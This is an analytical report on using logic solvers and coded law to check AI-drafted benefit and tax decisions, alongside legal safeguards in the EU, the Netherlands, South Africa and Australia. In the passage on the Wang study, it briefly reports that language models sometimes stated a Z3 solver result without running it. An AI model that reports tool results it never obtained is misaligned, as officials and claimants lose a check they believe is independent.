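The paper prints three of the coded rules, and one of them seems to be wrong. Under the regulation, a student must meet at least one exemption to be eligible. The coded version is

if Applicant_IsStudent, then Applicant_HasStudentExemption.

This rule makes every student exempt by definition and leaves out eligibility. If a county correctly refuses a student who has no exemption, the facts contradict the rule and the solver rejects the refusal. The rule should have been "if a student has no exemption, then not eligible". This error may explain why only the student cases produced mistakes.

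The printed income rule also omits an exception. According to the San Diego hearing decision, the ordinary income test does not apply to households with an elderly or disabled member. In this kind of logic, a separate rule cannot override an earlier one, so the exception has to be written into the income rule. Otherwise the solver will flag an error when a county correctly approves a pensioner whose income is above the limit.

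Even with correct rules, a decision can be consistent with the law without being required by it. The CalFresh checker tests whether the law, the facts and the decision can all be true together. A stronger test checks whether the same law and facts would also allow a different decision. If they would not, the law requires the decision. Suppose a county gives no reason for refusing someone with no income. The income rule covers only people above the limit, so the refusal does not contradict it and passes the first test. The refusal fails the second test because nothing in the law or the facts requires it.

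### A wrong limit and a misread payslip

In an invented example, a woman who lives alone earns $900 every two weeks. The county multiplies this by 2.167 to get a monthly income of $1,950.30. For 2019–20, the San Diego decision lists an ordinary income limit of $1,354 and a limit of $2,082 for households that qualify through another route, called modified categorical eligibility. The higher limit applies to her, so her income is low enough.

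A language model drafts a refusal using the lower limit. The checker now has three statements:

- GrossIncomeLimit = $2,082, from the coded law
- GrossIncome = $1,950.30, from the payslip
- GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit, the reason in the draft.

They cannot all be true. The solver reports the conflict, and an official can correct the draft before the woman receives it.

This works only if the limit is stored with the law. In the San Diego case, the researchers took the limit from the hearing decision and entered it as a fact about the case. That made no difference, because the man's income was above both limits. But if the checker took the woman's limit from the model's draft, it would compare her income of $1,950.30 with a limit of $1,354 and accept the refusal.

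Someone also has to keep the stored limits up to date. The higher limit comes from a policy that admits people with incomes slightly above the federal limit. NPR's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026) reports that President Trump has sought to restrict that policy. If the change takes effect and nobody updates the code, the checker will keep passing approvals the law no longer allows.

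Now suppose the model uses the correct limit but records the $900 as one week's pay. The woman's recorded monthly income doubles to $3,900.60, well above $2,082, and the model drafts a refusal. The solver finds the refusal consistent with the income and the limit. Even the stronger test passes, because the law does require a refusal at that income. The solver can't detect the error because it has only the recorded income, not the payslip.

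The agency could catch this mistake by checking the figure against payroll records, or by showing it to the woman and asking whether it is right before deciding. Small error rates can also compound, as in Australia's aged care tool. If a model reads each fact correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get ten facts right in only about 90% of cases. Even perfect legal code would not fix the other 10%, except where a misreading happened to cause a contradiction.

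### Facts, code and judgement

These systems can go wrong in three places, and each needs a different remedy.

| Source of error | Example | Effect on the solver | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts extracted wrongly | Two weeks' pay recorded as one | It reaches a wrong answer by valid steps | Payroll records or the claimant |
| Law coded wrongly | Every student counts as exempt | It repeats the mistake in every similar case | Legal review and test cases |
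| A term that needs judgement | Income a household can "reasonably" anticipate | It accepts whatever answer someone enters | An official who hears the claimant |

Robodebt's income averaging belongs in the second row, since a solver that contained the averaging rule would have confirmed the false debts.

The San Diego case shows why the third row matters. Counties may count only income that is reasonably certain to arrive. A program can add up the payments, but somebody has to decide whether they meet that standard. At the hearing, the man testified that his unemployment benefit might end that month. Without it, his income would have been $728.11, far below both limits.

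Trained people disagree about such questions. In *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), two annotators judged whether clauses in confidentiality agreements strictly implied a given statement, and they agreed in 81% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether the text was sufficient on its own or needed an unstated assumption. The study covered contracts, not benefit regulations, but a phrase like "reasonably certain" leaves at least as much room for disagreement.

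A language model asked to code a vague phrase may still produce a precise rule. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which presents a system for turning policy documents into rules, notes that ambiguous wording may lead to incomplete or incorrect rules. A program that stops at such a term and refers it to an official is safer than one that applies a threshold the model made up.

### Tax calculations with and without a solver

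*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) measured how much a solver helps when the answer is a sum of money. The study used 100 invented cases from the SARA test collection, each asking how much tax someone owes under nine sections of the US tax code. SARA's makers had edited those sections to remove ambiguity, so the cases largely avoid questions of judgement. An answer counted as right only if it matched the true amount to the nearest dollar.

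The researchers compared three methods. In the first, a model calculated the tax directly from the text. In the second, it wrote a Prolog program containing both the relevant law and the facts, and a separate engine ran the program. In the third, people had already coded the law, so the model coded only the new facts after seeing five similar solved cases. In the second and third, the system declined a case if the program produced no usable answer within ten seconds.

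They also estimated what mistakes would cost a company that promised to cover them. If an answer overstated the tax, the company would pay the full excess. If it understated the tax, the company would pay 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall exceeded $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever was larger. Declining to answer would cost the company $270, the average American's expense for filing a return.

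| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| o3 alone | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 codes the law and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 codes the law and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 codes the facts, people coded the law | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

The solver helped o3 in every respect. GPT-5 got fewer cases right when it had to write everything as code, mainly because it declined a third of them. Of its answers, 20% were wrong, compared with 24% when it worked alone. Its estimated cost still fell by more than half, because declining a case costs less than making a large mistake. By this measure, declining every case would have been cheaper than relying on GPT-5 alone.

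GPT-5 did best when people had coded the law. Five declined cases account for $13.50 of the $16 in the last row, so the nine wrong answers cost little. This method requires much more human work in advance, but an agency would need to code each provision only once and could then use that code for every claimant.

An agency can also accept an answer only if two separate attempts agree. With an older model, GPT-4.1, and hand-coded law, this reduced wrong answers from 8 to 5 but raised declined cases from 5 to 14. Requiring a program's answer to match the model's own direct calculation eliminated wrong answers, but the system then declined 53 cases.

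The cost formula suits a taxpayer better than a benefit claimant. It assigns no cost to a small underestimate of tax and counts a declined case as an ordinary filing expense. When a benefits system declines a case, the claimant has to wait for an official, and wrongly refusing benefits can leave a family short of food. An agency would need its own estimates of those harms before deciding how often the system should decline.

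### How accurately models translate policy into code

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments on SNAP and Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, that ran from June 2024 to February 2025. The researchers gave GPT-4o official state manuals and scored its summaries from 1 to 5. The SNAP summaries for every state averaged above 4 for accuracy but below 3.2 for completeness. When asked who was eligible in Georgia, the model began with an age range of 53 to 59, apparently taken from a passage about a work programme. In a separate test of chatbots without the manuals, answers to questions about specific incomes were the least current and the least specific to the state.

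Incomplete summaries are a serious problem for anyone who turns them into code, because a reviewer who compares only the stated rules, such as income limits, with the manual will not find a missing exception.

Newer models do far better on tax forms. Han and colleagues had models turn IRS forms and instructions into code, with one function for each box. They ran the program on sample returns, and the model rewrote the function for any box with the wrong value. They did the final test on accountant-written returns that the models had not seen.

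With web search but no program, GPT-6 completed 66% of the 2025 returns without an error. When it wrote a program, the first version got 95% right and the repaired version got all of them right. Most of the improvement therefore came from writing the program, before any repairs. Judging by the percentages, the two approaches were probably tested on slightly different numbers of returns, but that can't explain so large a gap. Claude Opus 5.5 depended more on repairs. Its first program got 52.5% of returns right, compared with 64% without a program, and repairs raised its score to between 85% and 95%, depending on the method.

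Code can score perfectly on test returns and still be wrong for some people. The returns used for repairs reached about 93% of the boxes but only 44% of the branches, the paths that code takes for different circumstances. The final test returns reached about 73% of the branches. The remaining branches presumably handle less common situations, where a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time.

Han and colleagues also checked 50 randomly chosen boxes in Opus 5.5's code against a reference program, using formal proofs that cover every possible input. The two programs agreed on 43. Opus 5.5 had made a mistake in six of the other seven, even though about 98% of the boxes in its repaired programs had the right values on the test returns. In the seventh, the reference program was wrong because it gave qualifying widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.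 Existing code is an imperfect standard for judging a model's translation.

Ordinary software can find some faults more reliably than a second language model. In an experiment reported in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), automatic checks found every structural fault that researchers had planted in sets of rules. When language models reviewed code and prompts containing 64 rules, they succeeded in only two or three of ten attempts to find a rule that could never apply. The automatic checks don't test whether a well-formed rule matches the law, so an agency still needs legal review.

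Agencies also have to run the solver themselves, because an answer that bypasses it is not an independent check, even if it is more likely to be right. Wang and colleagues asked models to translate contract clauses into logic and then classify them by running the solver Z3. The models sometimes reported a result without running it. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model's own answers were right 83% of the time, while those from actually running Z3 were right 74.5% of the time, mostly because the translations were incomplete or faulty.

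A fixed program also behaves the same way from month to month, whereas a language model can change without notice. Simpson and colleagues, whose company Aethis sells a system of this kind, tested models on rules with exceptions to exceptions. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers in seven of 68 cases about an invented spacecraft law, and repeated each error in all ten further attempts. By April, most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name was the same. A more detailed prompt had reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four but produced 20 wrongful approvals. Aethis's engine made no mistakes, but the test measured it against rules it already contained, so the result shows that it applied the rules consistently, not that the rules were right.

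### Early use by agencies

Among systems in live use, Michigan's food benefit system seems to come closest to this design. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes MiCARA, a tool that combines AI with rule-based indicators to look for mistakes before staff approve a case. It carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential payment errors, or about $9 per review. An eligibility specialist makes the final decision. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool's flags are wrong, and it is unclear whether the indicators contain the full eligibility law or only look for inconsistencies.

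States have a strong financial reason to buy such tools. Under a new federal law, most states with payment error rates of 6% or more will eventually pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. It includes overpayments and underpayments, but not wrongful refusals of eligible people. A state could therefore improve its rate by checking approvals carefully and leaving refusals unchecked, even though a legal solver can check both equally well.

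Outside benefits, Aethis is running a pilot in British immigration cases. Its system assesses whether people meet the legal requirements, and solicitors make the decisions.

### Why the method suits entitlement better than fraud risk

Once the facts are settled, the law determines whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and a formula usually determines the amount. A solver can derive both, and a claimant can dispute each fact or rule it used.

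No statute determines the probability that a claim is fraudulent, so a solver cannot derive a correct risk score from the law. It can check some related conditions, such as whether the agency respected a minimum gap between reviews. A finding of fraud also generally depends on what the person knew or intended, which is a matter of judgement.

Nevada uses software that gives possible SNAP errors a risk score so that staff can examine the most likely ones first. A legal solver could not correct that ranking, but once staff had verified a household's income and circumstances, it could recalculate the benefit. If the amount matched what the state was paying, staff could clear the household of a payment error, however high its score.

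## What the law requires of rules, models and reviewers

European law treats a learned model and a hand-written profile differently, even though both can pick the same person for a check. The EU's AI Act covers only AI systems, which leaves out most fixed rules. Data protection law covers both and restricts fully automated decisions. Courts in the Netherlands and South Africa have ruled against automated checks on human rights grounds, and Australia is still working out what to require after Robodebt. Most of these laws require an agency to have certain safeguards, but few require it to show that the safeguards correct mistakes.

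### Where the AI Act draws the line

The AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An explanatory passage excludes systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) include fraud detection trained on labelled transactions but exclude programs that follow fixed instructions, with no learning or logical inference at any stage. A model does not have to keep learning once it is in use, so CNAF does not take its model outside the Act by freezing it.

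The guidelines count expert systems as AI even though people write their rules, because an inference engine draws conclusions from those rules. A solver that checks benefit decisions against coded law would therefore probably fall under the Act, while Robodebt's averaging formula would not have. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, criticised their examples for having no obvious underlying logic.

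Regression is the hardest case for benefit agencies. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples of such methods. CNAF's risk model is a logistic regression. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, argues that the Act still covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to judge eligibility for benefits. That seems the better reading, because the exclusion is about making calculations faster. CNAF learned its model's weights from 12,000 checked files to score people, which is very close to the Commission's example of fraud detection. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

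| System | How it works | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| DUO's student grant profile | Officials chose three factors and their points | Outside |
| Robodebt's averaging, had it run in the EU | People coded a formula | Outside |
| The Dutch childcare risk model, had it still been running | Learned from claims marked correct or incorrect | Inside |
| CNAF's risk model | Logistic regression on checked files | Probably inside, but open to dispute |
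| A solver for benefit law | An engine draws conclusions from coded law | Probably inside |

### A discriminatory profile and a model among rules

The Act would have imposed no duties on DUO for its profile, because officials wrote it themselves, even though the profile contributed to far more frequent checks on students with a non-European background. An agency that wants to avoid the Act could replace a learned model with a similar profile.

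The exclusion could make such bias harder to find. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened an existing permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The permission previously covered providers of high-risk systems, meaning the bodies that develop them, and now extends to organisations that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, where the data are strictly necessary. This resolves part of the uncertainty that Holstege and colleagues described. But an agency with a hand-written profile cannot use the permission, because it has no AI system. It would need another legal basis or a route like the one DUO took through Statistics Netherlands.

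In the Dutch childcare case, the Act would have covered the risk model but not the all-or-nothing rule that officials applied afterwards. Even if Toeslagen had trained the model on better data, documented it and removed its bias, families would still have had to repay a whole year's benefit over a small gap in their receipts.

Before a public body uses a high-risk system, the Act requires it to assess the effect on fundamental rights, including how it will use the system and what harm people could suffer. This duty might have drawn attention to the rule, because an honest assessment of the childcare model would have had to mention the debts. The body must also report the results to a supervisory authority, but the duty to assess does not require it to change the benefit rules.

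### The duties for public benefits

The Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, points out that these include systems that public authorities, or those acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits. The category also covers systems they use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits.

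It is less clear whether choosing files for a check counts as evaluating eligibility. An agency could argue that its model only selects people to examine and that an official evaluates eligibility later, but that argument is weak where selection itself delays payment, as it did for new Dutch claimants. The Act exempts some systems that perform only preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, as individual risk scoring does. Models that select ordinary tax returns for audit fall outside the benefits category.

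The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They should be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The agency using it must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. A benefit system that locked assessors into its result, as Australia's aged care tool did when it was introduced, would have difficulty meeting these requirements.

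The duty is also hard to reconcile with hiding the score from officials, as DWP does for Universal Credit advances. An official who does not know that a model was involved cannot interpret or override its output. An EU agency could perhaps comply by having a separate team oversee the model while officials review cases without seeing the score.

The Act requires the provider to test the model against measures chosen in advance and to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The requirements for reviewers concern design, training and authority, so an agency could meet them without measuring how many wrong flags its officials catch. Ben Green wanted that kind of experimental evidence before an agency adopts a tool.

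None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Systems already in use before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. CNAF introduced its current model in January 2026 and normally leaves a model unchanged for years, so it may not have to meet these duties until 2030.

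### When a score is itself the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data regardless of the kind of program that processes them, so the Dutch data protection authority could act against both the learned childcare model and DUO's hand-written profile. The authority found that DUO had discriminated because it had no objective justification for its criteria. This test comes closer to requiring proof than the oversight duty does, since an agency can hardly justify a criterion that affects one group more if it has no evidence that the criterion helps to find misuse.

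Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The article does not distinguish between learned models and fixed rules. Calculating a debt and sending it out entirely by program, as in Robodebt's online phase, would clearly be a solely automated decision.

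Agencies often argue that an official makes the final decision. The Court of Justice limited that defence in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been required to.

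In that case, one private company sent its score to another. The same reasoning seems to apply to an agency that scores people and acts on the result itself. CNAF's ethics committee recorded a similar warning about French inspectors. Dutch childcare benefits are a stronger example, because a high score could leave a new claimant without money for months before an official decided on the claim.

Of the legal tests discussed here, the SCHUFA test depends most on what reviewers do. A rule that an official must sign every decision would not help an agency whose officials nearly always follow the score. But the test measures how much officials rely on the score, and they can depart from the score without making better decisions. If officials released a fifth of the flagged claims at random, the agency could argue more strongly that people make its decisions, but honest claimants would be no better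 protected from a wrong flag than if a computer had chosen those claims at random.

### The SyRI judgment and its limits

In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, was unlawful. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) describes how the system worked.

1. The public bodies taking part, which could include municipalities, the tax authority and the police, chose a risk model together with the social affairs ministry.
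2. They sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names and addresses with codes and combined the files.
3. The bureau compared the combined data with the risk indicators, then restored the identities of the people it had flagged.
4. The ministry examined those cases and looked for connections between them.

The government gave only a few examples of SyRI's indicators. One was that a person with several garages who had owned several vehicles had probably concealed assets. That looks like a hand-written rule, but the state kept the risk model and algorithm secret, even from the judges, so outsiders could not tell whether SyRI contained a learned model.

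The court tested the legislation against the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, and used the GDPR's principles to interpret that right. It accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a legitimate purpose and that the state could use new technology for it. But the legislation allowed the state to combine 17 categories of data, and people could find out little about how the state used the data. The court concluded that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and protecting privacy.

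The ruling was one of the first anywhere to stop a welfare fraud system on human rights grounds, but van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius judge its immediate effects limited. The court ruled on one piece of legislation in its particular circumstances and said little about automated fraud detection in general. Rotterdam used its learned model until 2021, and DUO used its profile until 2023.

The ruling also depended heavily on SyRI's secrecy. An agency can end such secrecy without making its selection more accurate. DUO's criteria, for example, were public all along. The court required the law to provide enough openness and protection to justify the intrusion, but it did not require the state to show how many honest people SyRI flagged, or how many of them the ministry's examination cleared.

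### South Africa's automated means test

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to some eight million adults with very little income. The state introduced it in 2020 during the pandemic and checks applicants against bank accounts and government databases. An applicant with more than R624 in a month does not qualify. Under regulations from April 2022, if the bank check and the databases conflicted, the bank check prevailed. The known checks are fixed rules, and nothing published about the case points to a learned model.

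A research institute and the campaign #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in the High Court of South Africa in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). They argued that the bank check could not distinguish income from other deposits, sometimes counted the same money twice within a household, and ignored fluctuations in earnings. In an invented example, a man earns R650 and sends it all to his wife. The check could show R650 for each of them, which is above the limit, although the couple has only R325 per person. If a neighbour paid R700 into the wife's account for her to pass on to somebody else, that could also count as her income.

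Judge Leonard Twala ruled largely in the applicants' favour in January 2025. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that the court invalidated the regulations authorising the automated bank and database checks. The court also ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop treating gifts and one-off payments as income, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. Gaffley adds that automation is not inherently unlawful but needs monitoring.

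The fall in the number of recipients to 5.6 million in 2022 is poor evidence of how many people the bank check wrongly refused. According to the court's figures, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but applications also fell, from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, so the share approved was about 69% in both months. Gaffley links the fall in recipients to the online process. People could now apply only online, but the government had also lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time. Many people may have been unable to apply, or may not have tried.

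The appeal rule was the clearest case of false assurance. The government conceded in court that people could not submit new evidence on appeal, so someone refused because of an old database entry could not send in proof that it was wrong. *Breaking barriers* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken, reports that the judgment required appeals to admit new evidence. At the later hearing, the applicants cited a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate for appeals (Roberts, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, 2026). When an appeal only repeats the first check on the same data, a high rejection rate does not suggest, as it normally would, that most of the original decisions were right.

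The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The government's lawyers argued that some checks are necessary whenever a state distributes public money, and that human processing for about 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis", according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. The scale is a difficulty, especially for a grant that the state reassesses every month, but officials could read new evidence from people who dispute a refusal without processing every application by hand. The treasury also warned of costs of R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That estimate depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of correcting wrong refusals.

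Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not given judgment by 25 November. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 and is delaying a permanent policy on income support until the court rules.

In one of their alternative requests, the applicants asked the High Court to order the government to report within six months on how it would fix the faults in the bank check, and to disregard the check's results until the court was satisfied that it had done so. Such an order would go further than the laws and rulings described here by requiring an agency to show that a safeguard works before relying on the system again.

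### Australia's plans after Robodebt

Australia's requirement to base benefits on what people earned in each fortnight should have prevented Robodebt. The royal commission therefore looked for ways to expose an unlawful program sooner. In 2023 it recommended that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions. Under this framework, people would have a clear route to a review, departments would explain on their websites how they used automation, and outside experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness.

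Publishing the formula would have been a strong safeguard against income averaging, because anyone who knew about casual work could have spotted the fault. Publication would protect people less from a learned model or a profile like DUO's, whose harm shows only in data about the people selected. The proposed audit body could cover those cases if it had access to such data.

More than three years later, the framework still does not exist. The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop one as part of its AI safety priorities, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Basic disclosure is also poor. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and published its findings in January 2026. Only four agencies disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published a policy on how they used the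 technology.

A 2026 government bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, wrote on LinkedIn that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review, iTnews reported.

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a private member's bill to set one standard for automated decisions across the federal government. The bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, provide human oversight and the power to override in high-risk cases, and offer a fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government has a majority in the lower house, so the bill needs its support to pass.

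A right to review mainly helps the people who use it. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) concludes that Australia's recent reforms have restored adequate ways to resolve individual grievances but neglect harm that affects many people at once. Robodebt supports this concern, because the department kept using averaging after a tribunal had rejected it in one person's case. Carney proposes new regulatory bodies and oversight that starts before complaints arrive.

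Chaney's power to override could have mattered more than a requirement for human oversight alone, because staff applied averaging themselves in the manual version of Robodebt. A legal power to depart from the formula might have let a compliance officer who doubted it, such as Colleen Taylor, protect the people whose files she handled, but not those whose files went to a colleague who trusted the formula.
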